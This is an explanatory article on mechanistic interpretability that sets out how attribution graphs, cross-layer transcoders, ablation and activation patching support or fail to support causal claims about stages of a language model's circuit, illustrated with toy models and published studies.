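# From attribution graphs to causal claims: interventions, mediation and rescue tests for stages of a circuit

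## Models, features and stages: what a causal claim about them says

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Its researchers often describe a language model's handling of a prompt as a series of stages, in which one group of components carries out a step, a later group carries out the next step on the result, and the output follows. Many recent descriptions start from an attribution graph, a diagram for a single prompt in which arrows run from active parts of the model to later parts and to the output. Readers naturally take an arrow between two stages to mean that the earlier one produces the later one. This is a causal claim, which researchers test by changing the earlier stage and observing the later stage and the output.

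### From tokens to logits

A language model receives a text and assigns a probability to each token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) that could come next. Almost all current models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes that architecture in terms that later interpretability research has widely adopted.

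The model first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the start of what Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream at that token's position. The model's layers then act one after another (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so a component in layer 3 can supply layer 20 directly, without involving the layers in between. There is therefore nearly always a possible route around any stage a researcher picks out.

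A layer consists of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The heads work in parallel, and each carries information from the stream at some token positions to the stream at another. The MLP takes the vector at one position at a time and passes it through a large set of artificial neurons. The numbers that heads, neurons and layers compute on a particular input are their activations. These differ from prompt to prompt, while the model's weights stay fixed after training.

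After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. To measure how strongly a model favours one answer over another, researchers usually subtract one logit from the other. In an example from *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024), the prompt is "The manager", the correct next word is "is" and the incorrect one is "are". A change that raises both logits equally doesn't affect the difference between them, so the difference measures the choice between singular and plural rather than how likely verbs are in general.

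### Features, circuits and stages

Single neurons are poor units of explanation because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. A feature is a direction or learned unit in a model's activations that tends to be active for one recognisable kind of content. To use features instead of neurons, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained an auxiliary network to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLPs from features, only a few of which are active at a time. A circuit is a part of the network that researchers think performs a particular task, and a stage is a group of features, attention heads or directions that carries out one step of that task.

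Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". In the attribution graph, features for a word such as "Digital" promote features for saying that word's first letter in the right place, and these letter features promote both a "say DAG" feature and the logit of the answer. A summary in two stages, words and then letters, would omit the direct edges from each group of features to the logit. The graph also describes a replacement model, a copy in which features stand in for the original MLPs, and this copy can reach the same output by a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues therefore checked their graphs by perturbing features in the original model. The results mostly agreed with the graphs qualitatively, with some deviations.

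### What "cause" means

In this field, saying that an activation causes an output means that the output would have been different if the activation had been set differently. Philosophers call this an interventionist account of causation, and *Causation and Manipulability*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys it. Low atmospheric pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings storms, so a low reading helps predict a storm. But pushing the needle down by hand does not change the weather. A test of whether the needle causes storms therefore has to set the reading rather than just observe it.

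The intervention must also be surgical, meaning that any change in the effect must come through the supposed cause. If an experimenter hands out a pill and the patients improve because they expect to, they have recovered after an intervention on pill-taking even though the drug did nothing. For a surgical intervention, the entry defines the effect of X on Y as the value Y takes when the intervention sets X to one value, minus the value Y takes when it sets X to another, in the same background circumstances. "This head affects the output" is therefore shorthand for a claim that names the two values of the head's activation and the prompt.

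Causal terms have exact meanings for a neural network. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) treats the network's computation graph as the causal graph, in which the input comes from outside and every activation is a known function of the input. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) defines a hard intervention as one that replaces a variable's function with a constant and leaves every other function unchanged. For example, the intervention written do(A = 0) sets A to 0 for every input, and the network then computes everything downstream of A as usual, using that 0.

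The two values compared to measure an effect often come from two runs of the model. The clean run uses a prompt that produces the behaviour, and the corrupted run uses a changed prompt that does not. In Mueller's example, changing "The manager" to "The managers" is enough, because it swaps the right and wrong verbs. For factual questions, some researchers instead add random noise to the tokens that name the subject, as *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) describes. Either way, the corrupted run supplies an alternative value for each activation.

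### Why a network is easier to experiment on than a person

A researcher can run a language model on the same input under any intervention, and so measure the intervention's effect on that one input. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that this avoids what statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. A doctor who gives a patient drug A can't observe what drug B would have done for the same patient on the same occasion, so clinical trials compare averages over groups instead. When Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues gave GPT-2 the prompt "The nurse said that", the probability was 3.1% for "he" and 22.4% for "she". When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" rose from about 0.14 to about 13.1. They also measured the effects of changing individual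 neurons and attention heads inside the model.

Geiger and colleagues draw a similar contrast with weather, brains and economies, whose small parts nobody can measure and manipulate with perfect precision. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) also notes that neuroscientists soon lose access to a neuron, because probes cannot stay in place indefinitely and neurons change over time. Researchers can return to an artificial neuron later and find it unchanged, and other laboratories can test it too.

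Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the example of a model that refuses some requests to explain how to interpret such results. If activations at some layer predict refusal, this shows only that refusal can be decoded from that layer. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, then they affect refusal under the conditions tested. Calling them *the* refusal mechanism, or expecting the same result on new kinds of prompt, would go beyond this result.

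That further step rests on assumptions, such as that the intervention did not activate a dormant parallel circuit. Papers seldom state these assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten interpretability papers and found none with a dedicated section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. Two other coders found no such section in a larger set of thirty papers, but they worked from titles and abstracts, which would be unlikely to mention one.

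### Three claims in one sentence

Return to the acronym, and call the word features A and the letter features B. Someone who writes that A produces B, which produces the answer, has made three claims:

1. A affects the output. If the word features had been different, the logit of "DAG" would have been different.
2. A affects B. If the word features had been different, the letter features would have been different.
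3. A affects the output through B. The change that the word features make to the letter features is, at least in part, what changes the logit.

The sentence "A produces B, which yields the answer" makes three causal claims. It states that A affects B. The word "which" adds that A affects the answer through B, because the B that yields the answer is supposed to be the one A produced. Explaining the answer by starting from A also implies that the answer depends on A. Authors and readers often infer one of these claims from another, but none of these inferences is safe.

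Suppose first that a researcher removes the word features and the logit of "DAG" falls. This shows that they affect the output, but not whether the letter features play a part, because the word features' direct edge to the logit could account for the whole fall.

Showing that A affects B and, in a separate experiment, that B affects the output does not establish that A affects the output. Mueller illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls down a mountain toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the survival did not depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have lived without it. The boulder endangers the hiker directly but also makes the hiker duck, and these two effects on survival cancel. The same cancellation occurs in arithmetic if B = A and the output is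 B − A. Changing A changes B, and changing B while holding A fixed changes the output, but when B is left to follow A, the output is 0 for every value of A.

Mueller thinks that failures of this kind should be the default expectation in real networks. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern showed that they cannot occur if every causal path from A to the output passes through B and A can bring about every value that B can take. The whole residual stream at the end of a layer might be such a bottleneck, but it is hard to interpret. Researchers usually want to talk about single neurons, heads or features, and there is no reason to expect these to be bottlenecks. This argument is based on architecture, not on measurements of how often dependence fails to carry through, but it is enough to show that researchers cannot assume the output depends on A just because B depends on A and the output depends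 on B.

A can affect B, B can affect the output, and A can affect the output without any of A's effect going through B. For example, let A be 0 or 1, let B = A, and let the output be A, or A + 1 if B is greater than 5. Changing A from 0 to 1 changes both B and the output, and setting B to 6 also changes the output. But A only ever sets B to 0 or 1, so none of its effect on the output goes through B. In a transformer, the more likely case is that A changes one part of B's activation vector while the output depends on a different part.

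The choice of which effect to measure also matters, because a search for what affects the output can miss much of what affects an intermediate stage. Mueller re-examined a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small open language model. The circuit contained a layer 3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but no edges led into that feature. The original method kept only components that affected the final logit difference. Mueller instead measured effects on the activation of the layer 3 feature and kept the rest of the method. This revealed earlier steps: features for particular numbers, then for sequences of numbers, then for increasing sequences.

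A mediator is a component that lies on a route from a cause to its effect. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, count every component of a network as a mediator between input and output. Vig and colleagues give an example from medicine in which a drug acts on a disease but also causes headaches, which patients treat with aspirin, and the aspirin itself affects the disease. To learn what the drug does by itself, a doctor has to separate its direct effect from its indirect effect through the mediator, aspirin. A researcher who claims that A works through B also has to separate the direct effect from the indirect one.

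### A toy model with two stages

A model small enough to work out by hand makes these distinctions clearer. It has one input, two stages, one component that runs in parallel with the stages, and one output.

| Symbol | Rule | What it stands for | Clean run | Corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | chosen by the experimenter | the prompt | 1 | 0 |
| a | a = x | stage A | 1 | 0 |
| b | b = a | stage B | 1 | 0 |
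| u | u = x | a parallel component | 1 | 0 |
| y | y = 2b + u + bu + 0.5a | the output, for instance a logit difference | 4.5 | 0 |

In the clean run, the four terms of the output are 2, 1, 1 and 0.5, which sum to 4.5. In the corrupted run, every term is 0.

By construction, A affects the output through B, because b copies a and the output depends on b. A also affects the output without going through B, through the term 0.5a, which corresponds to the direct edge from the word features to the logit in the acronym graph. The input also affects the output through the component u, which bypasses both stages.

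As long as nobody intervenes, a, b and u always have the same value, so a researcher who only recorded activations could not tell the rule b = a from the rule b = u. The two rules differ only in what would happen to b if someone set a by hand.

The remaining term, the product bu, contributes 1 to the clean output because b and u are both 1. If either were 0, the term would be 0, so crediting the 1 to b or u alone would be arbitrary. Real models have interactions too. Vig and colleagues found that some components of GPT-2 amplify one another's effects on gender bias, while others act more or less independently.

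## What an attribution graph shows and what it leaves open

The toy model's table of rules shows that b copies a and that y depends on both. A trained language model has no such table, and an attribution graph is an attempt to write one for a single prompt, with features in place of neurons. To build the graph, Ameisen and colleagues replace the parts of the model that are hardest to follow, correct the resulting copy so that it agrees with the original on that prompt, and then calculate how much each feature in the copy contributes to later ones.

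### A copy made of features

The MLPs are the hardest parts to follow because they are nonlinear. The effect of one input depends on the others, so an MLP's output can't easily be divided into contributions that add up. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) addresses this problem with transcoders, the same kind of auxiliary network that produced the features in the acronym graph. A transcoder takes the same input as an MLP and approximates its output by adding up one vector for each active feature.

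Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Write x(k) for the stream at layer k, f(k) for the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ(k) for the reconstructed MLP output. Then:

f(k) = JumpReLU(E(k) x(k))

ŷ(k) = D(1→k) f(1) + D(2→k) f(2) + … + D(k→k) f(k)

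E and D are matrices of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The training loss is the squared difference between ŷ(k) and the real MLP output, summed over layers, plus a penalty on feature activity. The largest version for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

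The replacement model uses these reconstructions in place of the MLP outputs. Its errors compound because earlier errors alter the stream that each layer's features receive. With the largest transcoder, the 18-layer model's replacement chose the same most likely token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, since the test used only those where the original predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November survey, still gives roughly this figure. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but on prompts for its own memory tasks, so the two numbers are not comparable.

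### Making the copy exact on one prompt

The replacement model gives a different answer from the original half the time, which makes it a poor guide to the original. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They correct each reconstructed MLP output by adding an error term, which equals the real output minus the reconstruction on that prompt. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each head takes from each token position, at their values in the original run. Transformers divide the residual stream before each layer by a number that depends on the stream's size, and the method freezes these denominators too.

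The local replacement model then reproduces every activation and logit of the original exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for the given input, because the error terms are specific to it. The exact match is also not evidence that the features are good, since a transcoder with useless features would match just as exactly, with larger error terms.

The benefit of treating attention and normalisation as constants is that the input to each feature becomes a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model. The only nonlinearity left is each feature's threshold.

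### Edges, influence and pruning

The graph has nodes for the tokens of the prompt, the active features at each position, the error terms and the likely next tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

edge(s→t) = activation of s × w(s→t)

where w(s→t) adds up all the linear routes from s to t, along the residual stream or through frozen attention heads. If a feature for the word "Digital" had an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature for saying "D", the edge would be 2. Routes that pass through other features appear as chains of edges instead. The edges entering a feature sum to its input before the threshold.

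To measure how much a node matters through chains as well as direct edges, Ameisen and colleagues compute its influence. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide the edges entering each node by their total, so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix A (here A and B are matrices, not stages). Each entry is the share of one node's input that comes directly from another. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the strength of that path, so A² contains the combined strength of all two-step paths, A³ that of all three-step paths, and so on. The sum over all lengths is

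B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)^-1 − I

where I is the identity matrix. The row of B for the answer's logit gives every node's influence on the answer.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves one node in ten and one edge in 500.

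Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than error terms. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that does not come from error terms, weighted by each node's influence on the answer. The stricter replacement score is the share of the influence on the answer that traces all the way back to the prompt. For a prompt that ends in "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. Pruned nodes count as errors, so pruning lowers both scores. On one acronym prompt, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 reduced completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

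Other groups have since built their own versions, which have reproduced many of the original findings, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and a small Llama model. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares training methods on a single larger model, Qwen3-8B. Its method replaces the penalty on activity with a fixed total of 360 active features per token, to be distributed over the layers. This left 27.1% of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained, against 32.2% for the older method with 452 active features, and raised both graph scores.

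### Supernodes

A pruned graph may still contain hundreds of nodes, many of them near-duplicates. In the acronym example, three features respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter, D, matters for this prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues merge the three into a supernode. A stage in such a graph usually means a supernode, and people decide by judgement which features it includes. None of the automatic clustering methods that Ameisen and colleagues tried covered all the groupings they needed.

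Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group features by how they respond to a few related prompts. They compared their groups with a human-made graph for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The human-made graph had 21 features in five supernodes and a replacement score of 0.30, while the automatic one had 458 features in eight supernodes and a score of 0.53. They then suppressed the features for another state and amplified those for Dallas, Texas and Austin. With the automatic groups, the answer changed to Austin for 40 of 49 states, compared with 38 for the human's groups from the Dallas graph and none for random features. The automatic groups therefore contain something the model uses, but success varied a lot by subject. Swaps worked for 73% of pairs of state capitals but only 19% of pairs of paintings,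 even after a search for the best combination and strength of intervention.

### The toy model as a graph

Suppose a researcher draws the graph for the clean run of the toy model and holds u constant inside the product bu, as the method does with attention patterns. Since u is 1 in that run, the product becomes b, and the output is y = 3b + u + 0.5a. The edges into y are 3 from b, 1 from u and 0.5 from a, which sum to the clean output of 4.5. The graph also has an edge of 1 from a to b.

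Dividing the edges into y by 4.5 gives shares of 2/3, 2/9 and 1/9. Stage A has a direct share of 1/9 and supplies all of b's input, so its influence on y is 1/9 + 2/3 = 7/9. The table compares these numbers with the effect of setting each variable to 0 in the toy model itself.

| Variable | Edge into y | Influence on y | Influence × 4.5 | Actual loss when set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 7/9 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
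| b | 3 | 2/3 | 3 | 3 |
| u | 1 | 2/9 | 1 | 2 |

The graph's edges are correct for a and b but wrong for u. Setting u to 0 removes both the term u and the product bu, but the graph keeps u frozen in the product, so it misses half the loss. Freezing b instead would make the edge from u correct and the edge from b too small. Edges that sum to 4.5 cannot all be correct, because setting either b or u to 0 removes the whole product.

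Influence can also be misleading when nothing is frozen. In the earlier example, where B = A and the output is B − A, the edges into the output are +1 and −1. Taking absolute values turns them into two equal shares, so A gets an influence of 1, the highest possible, even though removing A doesn't change the output.

### Are the edges correlational?

An edge in an attribution graph comes from the model's weights and its activations on a single prompt. Although this evidence involves no intervention, it isn't literally correlational, because a correlation is a statistic over many observations. In the toy model, a, b and u correlate perfectly, yet the graph has an edge from a to b and none from u to b.

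Ameisen and colleagues use co-activation statistics in one place, to find connections that hold across prompts. Two features may have a large weight between them but never be active on the same text, so the weight makes no difference in practice. To filter out such pairs, they multiply the weight from feature i to feature j by E[a_j a_i] / E[a_j], the average product of the two activations divided by the target's average activation. They warn that the result depends heavily on these statistics. The edges of a graph for one prompt don't include this factor.

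Researchers compute an attribution graph from a single undisturbed run of the original model, so the graph is only observational evidence about that model until someone intervenes on it. Researchers often describe the graph's edges in causal terms. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, call them "causal interactions" between features, and Draye and colleagues write that they "capture causal influence". Both descriptions are accurate for the local replacement model on the prompt studied, because removing a source there while holding the other features fixed lowers the target's input by exactly the edge weight. For the original model, however, Lindsey and colleagues claim only that the graphs provide hypotheses.

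A separate worry is that the method computes its linear weights from gradients, which measure the effect of very small changes. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) notes that attribution from gradients can approximate interventions unreliably. It cites a theorem that attribution methods that are linear and complete (the scores add up to the quantity they explain) can fail to beat random guessing at predicting how a model would respond to local changes. The toy graph fails in a milder way, since its edges add up perfectly but still give the wrong loss for u. The theorem shows that such failures are possible but not how often they occur, and Ameisen and colleagues found that influence tracked the effects of interventions fairly well.

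### Why attention went where it did

In a transformer, an attention pattern plays the part of u in the product because it determines how much of the information at one position reaches another. When the pattern is frozen, the graph shows what information moved but not why. Sometimes that reason is the whole explanation, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word rather than another.

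Ameisen and colleagues had the same difficulty with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The model correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to features active on the tokens after the letter B, but that does not explain how the model picked the right year. They concluded that for many prompts of this kind the graphs were essentially useless.

In July 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues) extended the method to attention. A head's attention pattern comes from scores, one for each pair of positions. Each score is the product of a query vector from the position that receives information and a key vector from the position that supplies it. Both vectors depend linearly on the stream, so if the stream is a sum of features, the score is a sum of terms, one for every pair of a query-side feature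 and a key-side feature (plus bias and error terms). The researchers also worked out how much each head contributes to each edge.

That calculation required a different kind of graph, because the number of possible chains of heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which describe the residual stream as a combination of features, at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. In this graph, edges through MLPs are no longer linear, so they may hold only very close to the prompt in question.

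For "Aunt Sally", the relevant heads attended partly to any name and partly to the name of an aunt or uncle. Other heads had already moved the information that the previous word was "Aunt" to the "Sally" token. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features on the key side, in somewhere between 3% and 10% of all heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". In the multiple-choice example, the heads attended to positions with "correct answer" features, and moving those features to a wrong option changed the model's answer.

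The extension also revealed a mechanism that the old graphs could not have shown. Haiku answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Both answers depend on rather similar features at the word "banana", but different attention heads carry them. One set attends when the colour fits the fruit and another when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side was enough to change the answer from yes to no.

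A head divides a fixed amount of attention among positions, so explaining why it attended to one also requires explaining why it did not attend to the others. The method still has no automatic way to find the terms that matter for this competition. Many heads can also contribute to the same edge. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reduces their number by training the model further so that its attention becomes sparse. Accounting for 90% of an average edge then took 3.4 times fewer heads than in the ordinary GPT-2, but the resulting graph describes the retrained model rather than the original. Draye and colleagues still follow the standard method of freezing attention and list attention attribution as future work.

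### Inactive features and error terms

An attribution graph includes only active features, but a feature can matter by being inactive. Haiku has features that promote saying it can't answer a question, and features for familiar people and things suppress them. When the model does answer, part of the explanation is that the "can't answer" features are inactive, and the graph omits this part. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin" and focusing on features active on at least one of the two prompts. This works when the researcher already suspects what to vary. A model has tens of millions of inactive features on any prompt, and a single graph doesn't show which ones could have been active.

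Error terms have the opposite problem. They appear in the graph as nodes, but they have no incoming edges and no interpretation. They represent whatever the transcoder failed to capture. In one example, a user asked for password-stealing malware in scrambled capitals and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. In the multiple-choice example, error terms hide much of how the "correct answer" features arise, even with the attention extension. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

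### The right output by another mechanism

A transcoder could have no reconstruction error on its training data and still compute its outputs differently from the model. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this with a small network that takes the absolute value of each number in a list, using one neuron for positive values and one for negative values. A transcoder trained on random lists recovers these neurons. Olah then repeated one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, until it made up about 5% of the data. The transcoder learned a feature for that whole list, because one active feature adds less to the sparsity penalty than three. Its output is right, but nothing in the original network detects the list as a whole.

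Olah mostly removed this feature by also training the transcoder to match the network's Jacobian, the matrix describing how each output responds to a small change in each input. He presents the result as preliminary.

An attribution graph can also omit a stage, which is a more serious problem for claims about stages. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* used a small network that computes a logical function in two steps. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the two-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits that matched its behaviour. This was possible because the transcoder's features can contribute to every later layer, and once a feature is active, an extra contribution adds little to the training penalty. In the toy model, b equals x on both prompts, so a feature driven by x could supply everything that b supplies to y. The reconstruction would be perfect,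 but stage B would be missing from the graph.

Ameisen and colleagues had seen a hint of this in a real model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph from per-layer transcoders contained a seven-step path made entirely of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer graph reduced the path to features in layer 1. This reduction is convenient if the seven steps only repeat one another, but the cross-layer graph also left out an interaction in the per-layer graph, where Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other over several layers. Only an experiment on the original model can show which graph is closer to the truth. So if an intermediate stage is missing from a cross-layer graph, that is weak evidence that the model lacks one.

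A transcoder that reconstructs MLP outputs more accurately may not represent the model more faithfully. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons of each MLP and trained a simple linear correction to the output. Compared with transcoders, this method reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately but came closer to the original model's predictions, which suggests that some of what transcoders reconstruct has little to do with the model's behaviour. Transcoders were still better at detecting specific word pairs. Across 13 public transcoders, they also found many features that closely matched a single neuron, and in late layers these often made up about half of all feature activity. In the transcoders they examined more closely, the other features varied more between training runs and did not match the MLP's Jacobian. A stage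 made of these other features may reflect the transcoder's training as much as the language model.

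## Ablation and patching: changing one component and reading the output

The simplest experiment on the original model tests whether stage A affects the output. A researcher overwrites one component's activation and compares the output with that of an unmodified run. The result depends on the replacement value, because later layers always receive some value from the component.

### What to put in place of the signal

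Zero ablation sets a component's activation to zero. This removes everything the component supplies, including information that is the same on every prompt, so it tests whether the model needs the component for any reason. But a zero doesn't indicate to later layers that the component is missing. If a neuron's activation lies between 8 and 12 on all normal text, 0 is an unusual input to the next layer.

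Mean ablation replaces the component's activation with its average over a set of prompts, which keeps only what is constant across the set. If every prompt stops just before a person's name, the mean keeps the information that a name comes next but not which name. Resample ablation uses the activation from another prompt, drawn at random from the set. Later layers then receive a value that the component does produce, but it carries information about the wrong prompt.

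A replacement can therefore do harm in two ways, which Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the prompt. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one or ends up with activations that contradict each other. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they propose optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least damage on average:

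a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( M(x, a), M(x) ) ]

Here M(x) is the model's normal output, M(x, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L is the loss that compares them. In practice, a starts at the mean and is improved by gradient descent.

Li and Janson compared the methods on indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" and should answer "John". For the median attention head or MLP in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Optimal ablation does the least damage by definition, but the size of the gap suggests that most of the damage from the other three methods comes from spoofing.

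Activation patching takes the replacement activation from one chosen prompt, so the researcher controls what changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Taking activations from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language and the kind of question, while taking them from an Italian version of the original prompt changes only the language. Each patch finds only the components that respond to what differs between its two prompts. A component that represents "this is a statement about a location" would have the same value for both landmarks, so patching it would change nothing.

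Researchers sometimes steer a feature past zero to a negative multiple of its value, for example from 4 to −8. This tests how the output responds to a strong push against the feature, and it can reveal an effect that is too small to see when the feature is set to zero. However, it replaces the original signal with an opposite one, and no prompt produces this state because transcoder features are never negative on real text.

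The table shows the result of applying each method to stage A of the toy model in the clean run, where the normal output is 4.5. The mean, resample and optimal values are based on two prompts, the clean one and the corrupted one, and the optimal value minimises the squared error over both.

| Method | Value in place of a = 1 | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Mean ablation | 0.5 | 2.75 | 1.75 |
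| Resample ablation | 1 or 0 | 4.5 or 1 | 1.75 on average |
| Optimal ablation | 0.66 | 3.32 | 1.18 |
| Patch from the corrupted run | 0 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Steering to −1 times the value | −1 | −2.5 | 7 |

The losses range from about 1.2 to 7 because the methods replace a = 1 with different values.

### Noising, denoising, necessity and sufficiency

With a clean and a corrupted run, a researcher can patch in either direction. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run, and if the behaviour breaks, the component's clean value was necessary for it. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run, and if the behaviour returns, that value was sufficient to restore it, even though all other activations not downstream of the patch stayed corrupted. Both conclusions hold only for the pair of prompts tested.

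Patching in the two directions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two components, A and B, that feed into a third, C, where only C affects the output directly. All three are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| Arrangement | Noising A | Denoising A |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | 0 AND 1 = 0, so the behaviour breaks | 1 AND 0 = 0, so nothing changes |
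| C = A OR B | 0 OR 1 = 1, so nothing changes | 1 OR 0 = 1, so the behaviour returns |

A is a real cause in both the AND and OR arrangements, but denoising misses it in the AND arrangement because B is still corrupted, and noising misses it in the OR arrangement because B is still clean. The product bu has a similar effect in the toy model, so noising a lowers the output by 3.5 while denoising it raises the output by only 2.5.

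Heimersheim and Nanda give a second example, with an early and a late stage. In an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising shows that the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words are all necessary. Denoising one component at a time identifies only the neuron. The neuron's clean activation already includes the effect of the head, so restoring that activation makes the head irrelevant. Successfully denoising a late stage therefore doesn't show which earlier stages it normally depends on.

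OR arrangements are common enough in trained models to matter, partly because some heads are redundant and others take over after an ablation. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sorted the edges of GPT-2 small's IOI circuit by whether they were found through noising, denoising or both. Edges found only by noising went into an AND group, those found only by denoising into an OR group, and those found by both into an additive group. They then removed one or two edges leading into the same component. Removing one edge did about as much damage as removing two in the AND group, but did little in the OR group. In the additive group, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

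Part of this result follows from how the edges were grouped, since an edge entered the OR group because noising it alone had little effect. The functions that earlier work had assigned to the heads provide better evidence. AND edges typically came from heads with different functions, as expected if their steps must combine, while OR edges almost always came from heads with the same function, as expected if they are duplicates. Most methods for finding circuits use noising, so they are likely to miss duplicates.

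### How much the choices change a result

To test a whole circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, define this faithfulness as

f = ( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(N) − m(∅) )

where m is the logit difference, N is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit and the model have the same logit difference.

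The same circuit can get different values of f, depending on the ablation value and the formula. Suppose the circuit in the toy model consists of A and B. With u at its corrupted value of 0, the output is 2.5 and f = 2.5/4.5 = 0.56. With u at its mean of 0.5, the output is 3.5. The model outputs 2 when every component is at its mean, so f = (3.5 − 2)/(4.5 − 2) = 0.6. Kevin Wang and colleagues, who described the IOI circuit in 2022, used a formula without this baseline, which would give 3.5/4.5 = 0.78.

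Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, were the first to compare such choices systematically. An earlier study had added random noise to the subject of a factual prompt and concluded that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early-middle MLPs. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on 145 pairs of prompts and also tried swapping the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. The peak in those layers was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping, and with swapping it hardly stood out.

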